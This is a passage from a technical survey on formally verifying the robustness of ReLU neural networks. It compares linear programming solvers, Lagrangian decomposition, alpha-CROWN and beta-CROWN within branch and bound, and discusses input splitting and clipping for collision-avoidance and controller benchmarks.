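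Raghunathan and colleagues tested two trained MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One was trained to limit its gradient, and the other was trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. At ε = 0.1, the linear program failed to certify 97% of 1,000 test images for the first network, but only 22% for the second. Attacks succeeded on 15% of the images for the first network and 18% for the second, and the semidefinite relaxation left 20% uncertified for each, so the two networks were about equally robust.

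The two networks have the same d, m and ε, so no growth rate in these quantities could predict the difference. The intermediate bounds were exact in both because there was only one hidden layer. However, on a typical image, 75% of the hidden neurons in the first network were unstable, meaning they could switch between active and inactive, compared with 20% in the second.

Mao and colleagues found a similar split for interval bounds when they trained the same four-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways. At ε = 2/255, the ratio of true width to interval width was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after training on interval bounds. Accuracy on unaltered images was 81.2% for the first network and 63.0% for the second. Adversarial training hardly changed the ratio from its value before training, so random weights may be a reasonable model for adversarially trained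 networks but a poor one for networks trained to be easy to certify.

Training can reverse the effect of depth. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on interval bounds, the bounds became looser up to seven layers and then tighter. The deeper networks were also less accurate, because training had to restrict their weights more strongly to offset the looseness added by depth.

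*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that small random changes to the weights of worst-case networks do not make the exact problem easy either. The result does not predict how long a verifier takes on typical trained networks.

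## Three CIFAR-10 convolutional networks: a general solver against specialised ones

With fast intermediate bounds, a verifier needs only one linear program for each margin. Branch and bound then solves another for every part it creates, so the number of programs grows with the number of splits. A benchmark of three CIFAR-10 networks shows how much time this takes.

### The benchmark

Lu and Kumar created the benchmark to test a method for choosing splits. De Palma and colleagues used 100 problems for each of its three convolutional networks, all trained on Wong and Kolter's bound:

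| Network | Convolutional layers | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2, with 8 and 16 filters | 3,172 |
| Wide | 2, with 16 and 32 filters | 6,244 |
| Deep | 4, with 8 filters each | 6,756 |

Each network also has a fully connected hidden layer of 100 units. The Wide network has the same layers as the 2018 MNIST network, but more ReLUs because the images are larger.

Each problem consists of an image, one wrong class and a radius. The verifier has one hour to prove that the wrong class never beats the correct one within the radius, or to find a counterexample. Lu and Kumar chose each radius by binary search, so that the problem would be moderately hard for a verifier based on linear programming. This leaves out problems that every method solves immediately and problems that none can solve. It also gives the three networks different radii, so a lower average time on one network does not mean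 that network is easier to verify in general.

The linear programming verifier, BaBSR, repeats four steps:

1. Take the unsolved part with the lowest bound.
2. Choose an unstable ReLU, using a quick estimate of how much each split would help, and create one part where it is active and one where it is inactive.
3. Update the intermediate bounds of both parts with interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's one-pass dual bound.
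4. Solve one linear program per part for the margin. If the minimum is positive, discard the part. Otherwise run the network on the program's optimal input, which may be a counterexample.

### Why a general solver is slow here

De Palma and colleagues solved the programs with Gurobi's dual simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the dual's feasible region. Each move requires a lot of computation. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 images, they stopped Gurobi after about as long as their own method took to run 400 iterations. The bounds became much worse, but the running time hardly fell, because even a few simplex steps took a long time.

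A general solver also does not exploit the structure of a convolution. The first layer of the Wide network has 768 weights, which a deep learning library applies to every patch of the image. A linear programming solver receives the same layer as a matrix with up to 196,608 nonzero coefficients.

Hardware also affects solving time. Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Classical linear programming solvers usually run on ordinary processors because, as *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains, GPUs do not easily accelerate the solvers' sparse linear algebra. De Palma and colleagues could run Gurobi on several parts of a problem in parallel, but only on six processor cores.

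### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) replaced the general solver with one designed for neural networks, in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. Their method cuts the linear program into one block per layer, solves each block with a formula, and then adjusts the blocks until they agree. To find a lower bound on the margin:

1. **Cut the program into blocks.** The bottom block contains the input box and the first weighted sum. Every other block contains the triangles of one layer and the weighted sum that follows them. Neighbouring blocks share only the pre-activations between them.
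2. **Copy the shared variables.** Let zₖ be the pre-activations that the lower block produces and yₖ the ones that the triangles in the upper block use. The program is unchanged if it includes the equations yₖ = zₖ.
3. **Replace the equations with multipliers.** Remove yₖ = zₖ and add ρₖ·(yₖ − zₖ) to the margin, where ρₖ has one multiplier per neuron.
4. **Minimise each block separately.** For the input box, set each coordinate to its upper or lower end, depending on the sign of its coefficient. For an unstable neuron, evaluate a linear function at the three corners of the triangle and keep the smallest value. For a stable neuron, compare the two ends of its range.
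5. **Add the minima.** The sum is a lower bound on the margin.
6. **Update the multipliers.** Raise a neuron's multiplier if its y is larger than its z, and lower it if y is smaller. Return to step 4.

The bound is valid for any multipliers. Every feasible point of the original program has yₖ = zₖ, so the added terms are zero there, and removing the equations only enlarges the set of points over which the minimum is taken. With the best multipliers, the bound equals the linear program's minimum.

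The three-neuron network shows the method at work. At ε = 1, the linear program's maximum for h₁ + h₂ is 4.5. Since this is a maximum, the method produces upper bounds and tries to lower them. Both neurons can share a multiplier ρ because they have the same range. The expression to maximise is then

(h₁ − ρy₁) + (h₂ − ρy₂) + ρ(z₁ + z₂),

where z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ + 2. Starting from ρ = 0, with a step size of ¼ and inputs set to 0 where their value makes no difference, the method gives:

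| ρ | Maximum of the two neuron terms | Maximum of the input term | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| ½ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| ¾ | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the neurons give y = 3 and the input gives z = 1. The difference of 2, multiplied by ¼, raises ρ to ½. In the second row, the neurons still give 3 and the input gives 2, so ρ rises to ¾. These two updates reach the linear program's answer.

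The bound of 6 equals the interval arithmetic bound, and De Palma and colleagues note that setting all multipliers to zero always gives interval bounds. One backward pass of bound propagation gives both a bound and better starting multipliers, and the method can then only improve on that bound. Within branch and bound, each new subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers.

### Stopping early and working in batches

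A verifier usually only has to determine whether the minimum of a linear program is positive, so it can stop as soon as any multipliers give a positive bound. If the task in the example were to prove that h₁ + h₂ stays below 5.5, the method could stop after one update. The dual simplex method also produces valid bounds as it runs, but its steps are so slow that it has few useful places to stop.

Each iteration consists of operations that deep learning libraries perform quickly on GPUs. Computing z from the layer below is a forward pass through one layer, and multiplying ρ by the transposed weights is a step of backpropagation. The library can apply convolutions directly, without writing out their matrices. It can also process many problems together, as it does with a batch of images in training. De Palma and colleagues bounded 300 parts at once on the Base network and 200 on the other two.

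Dvijotham and colleagues had already proposed a dual method with these advantages in 2018. It uses two multipliers per neuron, one for the weighted sum and one for the ReLU. The decomposition needs only the first, because each block keeps a ReLU and its triangle together. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the decomposition's bound is at least as tight as the 2018 method's for any choice of multipliers. Both methods have the same best possible bound, but the decomposition gets closer to it in the same time.

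The update in step 6 requires tuning a step size. The "proximal" version avoids this by adding a penalty on the squared difference between y and z. The penalty makes the blocks' solutions depend on each other, so the method improves them one layer at a time, using a formula for the best step at each layer. Each iteration makes more progress but takes longer. In the benchmark, 100 proximal iterations took about as long as 160 of the simpler kind or 260 of the 2018 method.

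### Time per subproblem

De Palma and colleagues ran BaBSR with different methods for bounding the margin and kept the rest of the verifier the same. The bound propagation rows use the better of Wong and Kolter's bound and the CROWN bound, which is usually tighter. The last column is the average time divided by the average number of subproblems the verifier bounded.

| Network | Method | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts | Time per subproblem |
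|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Gurobi | 1,352 s | 7,014 | 25% | 0.19 s |
| Base | Proximal | 809 s | 166,478 | 20% | 0.005 s |
| Base | Bound propagation | 2,418 s | 725,628 | 66% | 0.003 s |
| Wide | Gurobi | 1,237 s | 2,737 | 17% | 0.45 s |
| Wide | Proximal | 499 s | 80,704 | 10% | 0.006 s |
| Wide | Bound propagation | 3,043 s | 736,415 | 84% | 0.004 s |
| Deep | Gurobi | 783 s | 848 | 7% | 0.92 s |
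| Deep | Proximal | 207 s | 18,140 | 3% | 0.011 s |
| Deep | Bound propagation | 2,055 s | 382,353 | 53% | 0.005 s |

The proximal method was 40 to 81 times as fast as Gurobi per subproblem. This difference is not due to the algorithms alone, because the proximal method ran on a GPU and Gurobi on six CPU cores, and the times include choosing splits and updating intermediate bounds.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from working in batches. On the Base network, the proximal method took about 0.005 seconds per subproblem, or 1.5 seconds for a batch of 300. If Gurobi kept all six cores busy, each of its programs took about 1.2 seconds. The proximal method was no faster on a single program, but the GPU finished 300 in the time the processor took to finish about seven. On the Deep network, Gurobi took about 5.5 seconds of a core's time per program, while the proximal method took about 2.3 seconds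 for a batch of 200.

The overall times differ by much less than the times per subproblem, partly because timeouts make up most of the averages. A problem that times out counts as 3,600 seconds, so the 25 timeouts contribute 900 of Gurobi's 1,352 seconds on the Base network. On the problems each method solved, the averages were about 603 seconds for Gurobi and 111 for the proximal method. The ratio is also about five on the other two networks, though the two methods did not solve exactly the same problems.

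The subproblem counts are not a reliable measure of tightness either. The proximal method has to split more often because it stops before reaching the exact minimum, but it also processes many more subproblems in any run that lasts the full hour.

Bound propagation was the fastest method per subproblem but the worst overall. On the Wide network, it examined over 700,000 subproblems on average and still timed out on 84% of the problems. Its bounds improved too little after each split, so it worked quickly through many subproblems that it could not discard.

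Computing tighter intermediate bounds with Gurobi would have taken far too long. The Base network has 1,124 hidden neurons after the first layer and the Deep network has 4,708. Solving two programs per neuron would mean 2,248 and 9,416 programs per subproblem. At the average times in the table, this would take about seven minutes on the Base network and more than two hours on the Deep one, before the first split. These are overestimates because the programs for earlier layers are smaller and stable neurons can be skipped. With quickly computed intermediate bounds, one program took only a few seconds of a core's time, but each problem required hundreds or thousands of them.

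### Fewer subproblems

De Palma and colleagues also reduced the number of subproblems by choosing better splits. Their rule uses a quick score to select up to two candidate neurons in each layer. It then computes fast bounds for both halves of each candidate split and picks the split whose weaker half has the highest bound. With the proximal method, this reduced the average number of subproblems on the Deep network from 15,443 to 1,702, and the time from 234 to 32 seconds.

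Tighter intermediate bounds reduced the number of subproblems further, but updating them after every split took time. On the Base network, computing them only once, before any splits, raised the average from 56,824 to 97,219 subproblems but cut the time from 385 to 329 seconds.

The complete verifier, BaDNB, combines these changes and runs more iterations per subproblem when further splitting brings little improvement. It took 309 seconds on the Base network, 166 on the Wide and 10.5 on the Deep. On the Deep network, it was about 20 times as fast as BaBSR with the same proximal bounds and needed 368 subproblems instead of 18,140.

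On larger networks, solving even one linear program with quickly computed intermediate bounds becomes slow. De Palma and colleagues tested two other CIFAR-10 networks, one with about 49,400 ReLUs for a radius of 2/255 and one with about 16,600 for a radius of 8/255. (The paper lists these totals the wrong way round.) On the larger network, Gurobi averaged about 41 seconds per subproblem and timed out on 26% of the problems, while BaDNB averaged 0.10 seconds and timed out on 5%. On the smaller network, Gurobi averaged 4.7 seconds and timed out on 36%, while BaDNB averaged 0.04 seconds and timed out on 14%.

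### Optimising the slopes: α-CROWN

Bound propagation did badly in this comparison because it used a fixed slope α for the lower line of each unstable ReLU. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treated these slopes as variables and improved them with gradient steps on a GPU. The method, now called α-CROWN, was 10 to 100 times as fast as solving a linear program.

If the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's minimum, so α-CROWN cannot give a tighter bound. But α-CROWN also computes the intermediate bounds by bound propagation, and these depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Better slopes can therefore shrink the triangles as well as improve the final bound. A linear program cannot do this because l and u are constants in the constraint h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which would become nonlinear if they were variables.

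For example, suppose we want an upper bound on q − 0.44(h₁ + h₂) in the three-neuron network at ε = 2. The true maximum is 0. The third neuron's pre-activation is h₁ + h₂ − 4.2. As in the earlier calculation at this radius, the lower bound on h₁ + h₂ is −1.25 with Wong and Kolter's slopes and 0 with α = 0.

- With Wong and Kolter's slopes, the third neuron's range is −5.45 to 3.3. A linear program with this range allows q = 0.47 when h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Its maximum is 0.47, no matter how precisely the solver works.
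- With α = 0, the third neuron's range is −4.2 to 3.3. The slanted line becomes q ≤ 0.44(h₁ + h₂), so bound propagation gives the exact answer of 0.

The improvement comes entirely from the intermediate bounds. A linear program with the range −4.2 to 3.3 would also give 0. Xu and colleagues show the same pattern on a trained network. The optimised slopes soon gave a better bound than a linear program built from the original intermediate bounds, but a new linear program built from the improved bounds was slightly tighter. Solving linear programs for every neuron, as Salman and colleagues did, would be at least as tight, but α-CROWN gets some of that benefit without solving thousands of programs.

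The joint optimisation is not convex, so gradient steps may not find the best slopes. The proof is still valid, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a correct bound.

### Including the splits: β-CROWN

α-CROWN has a weakness inside branch and bound. When a split makes a neuron inactive, the method sets h = 0, but ignores that the remaining inputs must satisfy z ≤ 0. A linear program includes this condition as one more constraint.

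For example, take the three-neuron network at ε = 1 and consider the part where the first neuron is inactive. Then h₁ = 0 and the slanted line for the second neuron gives

h₂ ≤ ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 2).

The largest value of the right-hand side over the box is 3, at the input (1, −1). But this input makes the first pre-activation x₁ + x₂ + 1 equal to 1, so it is outside this part. The linear program excludes it and gives 2.25, while the true maximum is 2.

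Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN* by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the example, −(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is never negative where the first neuron is inactive, so adding β times this expression to the right-hand side keeps the upper bound valid. With β = ¾, the terms in x₁ cancel and the bound becomes 0.75 − 1.5x₂, which is at most 2.25. This matches the linear program's answer and needs only one extra term in the backward pass. They proved that, with fixed intermediate bounds and the best α and β, the result equals the linear program's minimum.

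The multipliers can also show that a part contains no inputs. At ε = 0.9, either first-layer neuron can be inactive, but not both at once, because that would require x₁ ≤ −1. If both splits have the same multiplier β, they add −β(2x₁ + 2), which is at most −0.2β, to the upper bound. The bound therefore falls without limit as β grows, which proves that the part is empty. α-CROWN has no such test. With α-CROWN alone, Xu and colleagues' verifier could fail to reach an answer even after splitting every neuron, so they had to call a linear programming solver when too many unsolved parts accumulated.

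Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the same 300 problems. The table adds the results from De Palma and colleagues for Gurobi and the proximal method:

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s, 25% timeouts | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| BaBSR with proximal method | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| α-CROWN | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
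| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, older splitting rule | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, newer splitting rule | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The older splitting rule comes from BaBSR and the newer one from BaDNB. The times come from different machines, so small differences mean little. But on the Base network, Gurobi took more than 300 times as long per subproblem as β-CROWN with the newer rule. β-CROWN examined 208,018 subproblems in an average of 118 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds each.

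Fast subproblems can also make up for a loose relaxation. On the small MNIST convolutional network in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, with ε = 0.12, exact solutions to the linear programs proved 242 of 1,000 images robust. In the same setting, β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 727, taking an average of seven seconds per image. At most 732 could be robust, because attacks ruled out the rest. Each subproblem is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier, but splitting removes the triangle relaxations that cause the error.

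Wang and colleagues acknowledged that branch-and-bound verifiers could handle only relatively small networks, far from the scale of ImageNet.

### General solvers on GPUs

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that GPUs could not accelerate linear programming verifiers. General solvers have since begun to run on GPUs, using a different kind of algorithm.

Most of them build on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) describes the method as taking gradient steps in the program's variables and in the multipliers of its constraints, and moving any value that leaves its allowed range back to the nearest end. Each step multiplies a vector by the constraint matrix or its transpose. According to *D-PDLP* (2026), such solvers scale to very large programs because they avoid the matrix factorisations that classical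 methods use to solve systems of equations.

These methods used to have a reputation for imprecise solutions, according to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), but they now compete with classical solvers on some problems. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares five GPU solvers with Gurobi on 18 large relaxations of mixed-integer programs, at high accuracy and with a five-hour limit. Gurobi solved 14, and the GPU solvers each solved between 14 and 17. Solving times for individual programs differed greatly. One took Gurobi 1,862 seconds and the GPU solvers between 3 and 6. Another took Gurobi 413 seconds, while the only GPU solver to finish needed more than three and a half hours.

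No one seems to have published a test of these solvers on neural network verification, so it is unclear which of these results a verification program would resemble. Some of their features would suit verification. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) proposes a method that solves whole batches of programs at once on a GPU, as Lagrangian decomposition does for neural networks. *H-PDLP* (2026) presents a solver that can also prove that a program has no feasible point, which would help discard empty parts after a split. High accuracy may also be unnecessary. Every variable in a verification program has a finite range, so even rough multipliers give a valid bound. But a general solver would still treat a convolution as a sparse matrix and keep the intermediate bounds fixed.

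Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming appeared in November 2026. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. This settles a theoretical question, but any practical speed-up must be shown separately.

Linear programming on CPUs can still be faster than GPU verification when it reduces the number of subproblems enough. *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses it to find the best final linear bound on a nonlinear function when verifying safety properties of computer-controlled physical systems. On some of the hardest problems, this was faster than the leading GPU verifiers based on branch and bound, because the tighter bounds required far fewer splits. The method does not yet run on GPUs.

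## Splitting an input set that is too large for one relaxation

The verifiers in the CIFAR-10 benchmark tightened their bounds by splitting on neurons. A verifier can also split the input set, as in the three-neuron example, and take the worst result among the parts. Whether this works depends mainly on the number of inputs.

### What splitting guarantees

Anderson and colleagues analysed this method for the triangle relaxation. They maximise a weighted sum c·h of ReLU outputs, as with h₁ + h₂ in the three-neuron network, so a smaller bound is tighter.

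The largest of the parts' maxima is a valid bound for the whole set, because the true worst input lies in one of the parts. The proof that splitting never loosens the bound covers one hidden layer, but the argument works at any depth if no part uses wider intermediate bounds than the whole set did. A verifier can ensure this by keeping the old intermediate bound wherever the new one is wider. Splitting may still leave the final bound unchanged.

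Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, also show that the error vanishes as the parts shrink. For one hidden layer, they bound the error by a constant L times the largest diameter of any part, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two points. The error goes to zero if the same L works for every part. Their proof picks a point where every pre-activation is at its lower bound at once, and such a point need not exist. But a direct calculation gives the same result with an explicit constant:

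1. Take the input x at which the program reaches its maximum, and run the real network on x. The true maximum is at least this real output.
2. At neuron i, the relaxed output exceeds the real one by at most the triangle's peak height, −uᵢlᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ). Only neurons with a positive weight cᵢ can raise the sum this way.
3. The peak height is at most a quarter of the width uᵢ − lᵢ, and the width is at most ‖wᵢ‖₂ times the diameter D.

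The error is therefore at most D/4 times the sum of cᵢ‖wᵢ‖₂ over the neurons with positive cᵢ. Halving every part's diameter halves this limit.

A finite number of parts can also remove the error completely. If the cuts follow the surfaces where each neuron's pre-activation is zero, every ReLU is stable in every part and the programs contain no triangles. Splitting on n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ parts. In low dimensions most of them are empty, because n flat cuts divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cuts out of n. With 100 neurons and five inputs, the limit is about 79 million pieces instead of about 10³⁰.

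### Choosing one cut

Since the full partition is usually too large, Anderson and colleagues looked for the best single cut of this kind. Cutting where zᵢ = 0 removes neuron i's triangle. The total error is at most the sum of the weighted peak heights, so their rule removes the largest term. It cuts along the neuron with the highest value of

cᵢ × (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

ignoring neurons with negative weights. This takes one pass over the neurons, and each part's program needs only one extra linear constraint. The cut usually runs diagonally through the box. For a first-layer neuron, splitting on the neuron and cutting the input set are the same operation.

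A verifier can get more parts by cutting along the p highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 2ᵖ parts, or by applying the rule again to the part with the highest bound, as in branch and bound.

The rule minimises a limit on the error, which can fall without the error falling. In the three-neuron network at ε = 1, cutting along either first-layer neuron halves the limit from 1.5 to 0.75, but the program's maximum for h₁ + h₂ stays at 4.5. The cut at x₁ = 0, which the rule does not consider, gives the exact answer. For a single cut, a verifier could try every neuron and solve two programs for each, but Anderson and colleagues proved that choosing the best set of several first-layer neurons is NP-hard.

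### Experiments on small networks

The rule worked well on a classifier for the Iris data set, which contains measurements of flowers. The network had four inputs and a single layer of three ReLUs, and classified 97% of the test flowers correctly. For ten flowers at ε = 0.1, the linear program without splitting proved none robust. Splitting along the neuron chosen by the rule proved all ten robust, while splitting along either of the other two proved none. The average time rose from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds, as expected when solving two linear programs instead of one.

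Anderson and colleagues then tested larger random networks. In the first series, they varied the number of inputs from 5 to 100, with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, five outputs and ε = 0.5. The table gives the reduction in the linear program's bound after one cut:

| Inputs | Normally distributed weights | Uniformly distributed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
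| 40 | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 80 | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 3.4% |

The paper describes the benefit as fairly constant at 5% to 10%, but five of the twelve reductions are below 5%. Each entry comes from a single network, so the results show no clear trend in either direction. The paper also interprets this as a test of width, although the hidden layer had 100 neurons throughout.

Using a tighter relaxation helped much more than splitting the input set once. With five inputs and normally distributed weights, one split lowered the linear program's bound from 126.93 to 117.92, while the semidefinite relaxation gave a bound of 16.82 without any splitting. With 100 inputs, the semidefinite bound was still less than a fifth of the linear program's, but it took about five seconds to compute, compared with 0.8 seconds for the linear program.

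In the second series, the networks had five inputs and between one and six hidden layers of ten neurons:

| Hidden layers | Linear program | After one cut | Reduction | Semidefinite relaxation, no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 7.03 | 30.8% | 4.70 |
| 2 | 46.29 | 44.89 | 3.0% | 2.42 |
| 3 | 626.96 | 626.96 | 0.0% | 36.29 |
| 4 | 5,229 | 5,229 | 0.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 37,626 | 37,626 | 0.0% | 629 |
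| 6 | 326,744 | 326,743 | 0.0% | 3,245 |

The cut had almost no effect in networks with three or more layers, because it removes only one triangle in the first layer, while the errors of all the other neurons grow from layer to layer. Splitting the box in half still lowered the semidefinite relaxation's bound by 5% to 20% in the networks with two to six layers.

The choice of cut may also have contributed to the poor result for linear programs. In a deeper network, first-layer neurons have no direct weights cᵢ on the output, so Anderson and colleagues had to make up substitutes. They used the most active first-layer neuron and a second one chosen at random. The cut may therefore have had little relation to the output. The experiment also split the input set into only two parts, so it does not show how fast the bound would improve with thousands.

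### The number of parts

Halving every side of a box with d dimensions produces 2ᵈ parts. Five inputs give 32 parts, and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image give a number of parts with 925 digits.

With a uniform grid, reducing the error bound tenfold takes 10ᵈ parts for d inputs, or 100,000 for five, because the bound is proportional to the diameter of the parts. Branch and bound can use far fewer because it keeps splitting only the parts where it has not yet proved the property.

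In high dimensions, however, each cut tightens the bounds very little. Suppose the box has equal sides and a first-layer neuron has weights of equal size on all d inputs. Halving one side of the box then narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs but only 0.016% for 3,072.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard example of a low-dimensional task is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft is near. Each network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The properties to prove often cover wide ranges of these values rather than a small neighbourhood of one input.

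On this benchmark, the α,β-CROWN verifier splits the input box into smaller boxes, using branch and bound with the bounds of α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues report that it bounded more than seven million subproblems to prove 138 properties. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, reduces this number by removing the regions of each box that are already settled.

Bound propagation gives a linear function of the input that is never above the margin. If this function is negative somewhere in the box, the verifier cannot verify the whole box with it. But the margin is positive wherever the function is positive, so only the rest of the box needs more work. Ordinary branch and bound splits the whole box again, including the part already verified.

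For example, in the three-neuron network at ε = 1, the backward pass gives a lower bound of −x₁ on the margin. This proves robustness for every x₁ below zero, leaving only the half of the box where x₁ is between 0 and 1. Both first-layer neurons are stable in that half, so a second pass completes the proof without branching.

Zhou and colleagues use this information in two ways:

- **Relaxed clipping** replaces the box with the smallest box that contains the unsettled region. Suppose the linear function falls to −m at its lowest corner. Clipping moves a side of the box exactly when changing that one coordinate, from its value at this corner, could raise the function above zero. The new side follows from a simple formula.
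- **Complete clipping** keeps the linear condition itself and uses it to tighten the intermediate bounds of selected neurons. With one condition, this is a linear program over a box with one extra constraint. Sorting the coordinates finds its best multiplier exactly. With several conditions, the method improves one multiplier at a time.

Complete clipping runs on a GPU. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Gurobi took about 880 times as long as complete clipping to reach similar accuracy, even when limited to ten steps per linear program.

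The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties proved. Relaxed clipping here runs after each cut, so that each half can shrink separately.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| Stability of controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.33 million, 84 s |
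| Networks in computer systems | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but it was the fastest method only on the controllers, where it reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. On the third benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping, because tightening the intermediate bounds took more time than it saved.

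### Controllers over large regions

Input splitting suits feedback controllers because they have few inputs, which are the variables that describe a physical system's state. To show that a controller is stable, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, positive at every other state, and decreasing as the system moves. The verifier must prove that the function decreases throughout the region where the controller should work.

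Zhou and colleagues tested two such problems for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, moving in a vertical plane. They allowed three days for each. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN solved neither. For the smaller region, relaxed clipping succeeded after 58 hours and 2.63 billion subproblems, and complete clipping after 22 hours and 1.11 billion. For the larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems. Input splitting can therefore handle regions far too large for one relaxation, but it can require more than a billion subproblems even when the input has only a handful of dimensions.

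### Regions that are not boxes

Some of this work is wasted if the region to verify is not a box. A verifier that encloses a slanted region in a box also has to check the corners of the box that lie outside the region, where the property may be false.

*Fit-LRP* proposes a remedy for regions made up of polytopes (shapes with flat sides). It still computes a linear bound on the output over a box, but then maximises this bound over each polytope with a linear program. Each program has only one variable per system state, so it is much smaller than the triangle relaxation.

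One test problem concerns a spacecraft's speed limits as it approaches another spacecraft. The proof must show that a function is negative for all positions and speeds in octagonal regions, with the dock removed from the middle. For the diagonal speed limits, the maximum over the enclosing box was +23.1, at a corner outside the octagon. The maximum over the actual region was −0.82, which completed the proof without any splitting.

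The other two problems use Lyapunov functions, one for a robot arm with four state variables and one for an epidemic-control system with eight. Each Lyapunov function is a ReLU network, and the method divides the state space into regions where all of that network's ReLUs are stable, as Anderson and colleagues' exact partition does. The arm's Lyapunov network has 42 ReLUs, which could in theory have more than four trillion on/off combinations, but only 3,068 occur in the region to verify.

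The table compares three approaches by running time and number of subproblems:

| System | Separate regions or limits | Clipping on a GPU, undivided | Clipping on one CPU core, divided | New method on one CPU core, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 8 | 7.5 s, 21 | 6.6 s, 28 | 3.0 s, 8 |
| Robot arm | 3,068 | 27,205 s, 56.5 million | 9,701 s, 303,942 | 8,253 s, 135,290 |
| Epidemic | 2,710 | 25,665 s, 127.3 million | 6,078 s, 474,538 | 4,178 s, 38,356 |

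On the epidemic problem, a single processor core was 6.1 times as fast as the GPU. Most of this advantage comes from dividing the problem into regions. Clipping on one core was already 4.2 times as fast as on the GPU once it used these regions. Adding the exact final programs to clipping, with no other change, reduced its time by only 5%. The rest of the gain came with a simpler branch-and-bound procedure.

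The exact programs helped most in the hardest regions. In one region of the robot arm problem, where the function stayed below zero by only 0.00005, clipping needed 36,372 subproblems. With the exact programs it needed 1,890, and the time fell from 103 to about 10 seconds. Finding all the regions becomes difficult for larger networks, which limits this way of dividing the work.

### Why verifiers split image networks on neurons

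An image network has thousands of inputs, so splitting the range of one pixel hardly changes the problem. In a convolutional layer, the split affects only the neurons whose patches contain that pixel. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, these neurons occupy at most nine of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 image.

A verifier that splits on neurons can choose those with a large effect on the margin, including later-layer neurons that depend on every pixel, so a few splits may be enough.

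Clipping also works with neuron splits. Requiring a neuron to be active or inactive implies a linear condition on the pixels, and Zhou and colleagues use complete clipping to tighten other neurons' bounds with it. The gains are smaller than for controllers. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126, out of at most 168, on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, and from 135 to 140, out of at most 157, on Tiny ImageNet.

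Relaxed clipping rarely shrinks the box when the input is an image. It can move a side only if changing one pixel value would be enough to make the linear function positive, and each of the 3,072 values contributes only a little.

### Rotating an image

Some sets of images can be described by a few parameters, even though each image has thousands of pixels. The rotations of a given image, for example, differ only in their angle, so the verifier can split the range of angles instead of the ranges of individual pixel values.

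Testing a classifier at many rotation angles does not prove that it is correct over the whole range. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that a classifier could be correct at 30° and 30.00009° and still fail in between. They add layers in front of the classifier that compute the pixels from the angle, so an ordinary verifier can treat the angle as the input.

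Pixel values do not change linearly with the rotation angle. In a 28 × 28 image, a rotation of 2° moves the corners by about 0.7 pixels, so a pixel near the edge of a pen stroke can change from black to nearly white. Even over this small range, straight lines enclose the pixel's values only loosely. On a small convolutional MNIST network, a single relaxation proved robustness only up to 0.44° on average.

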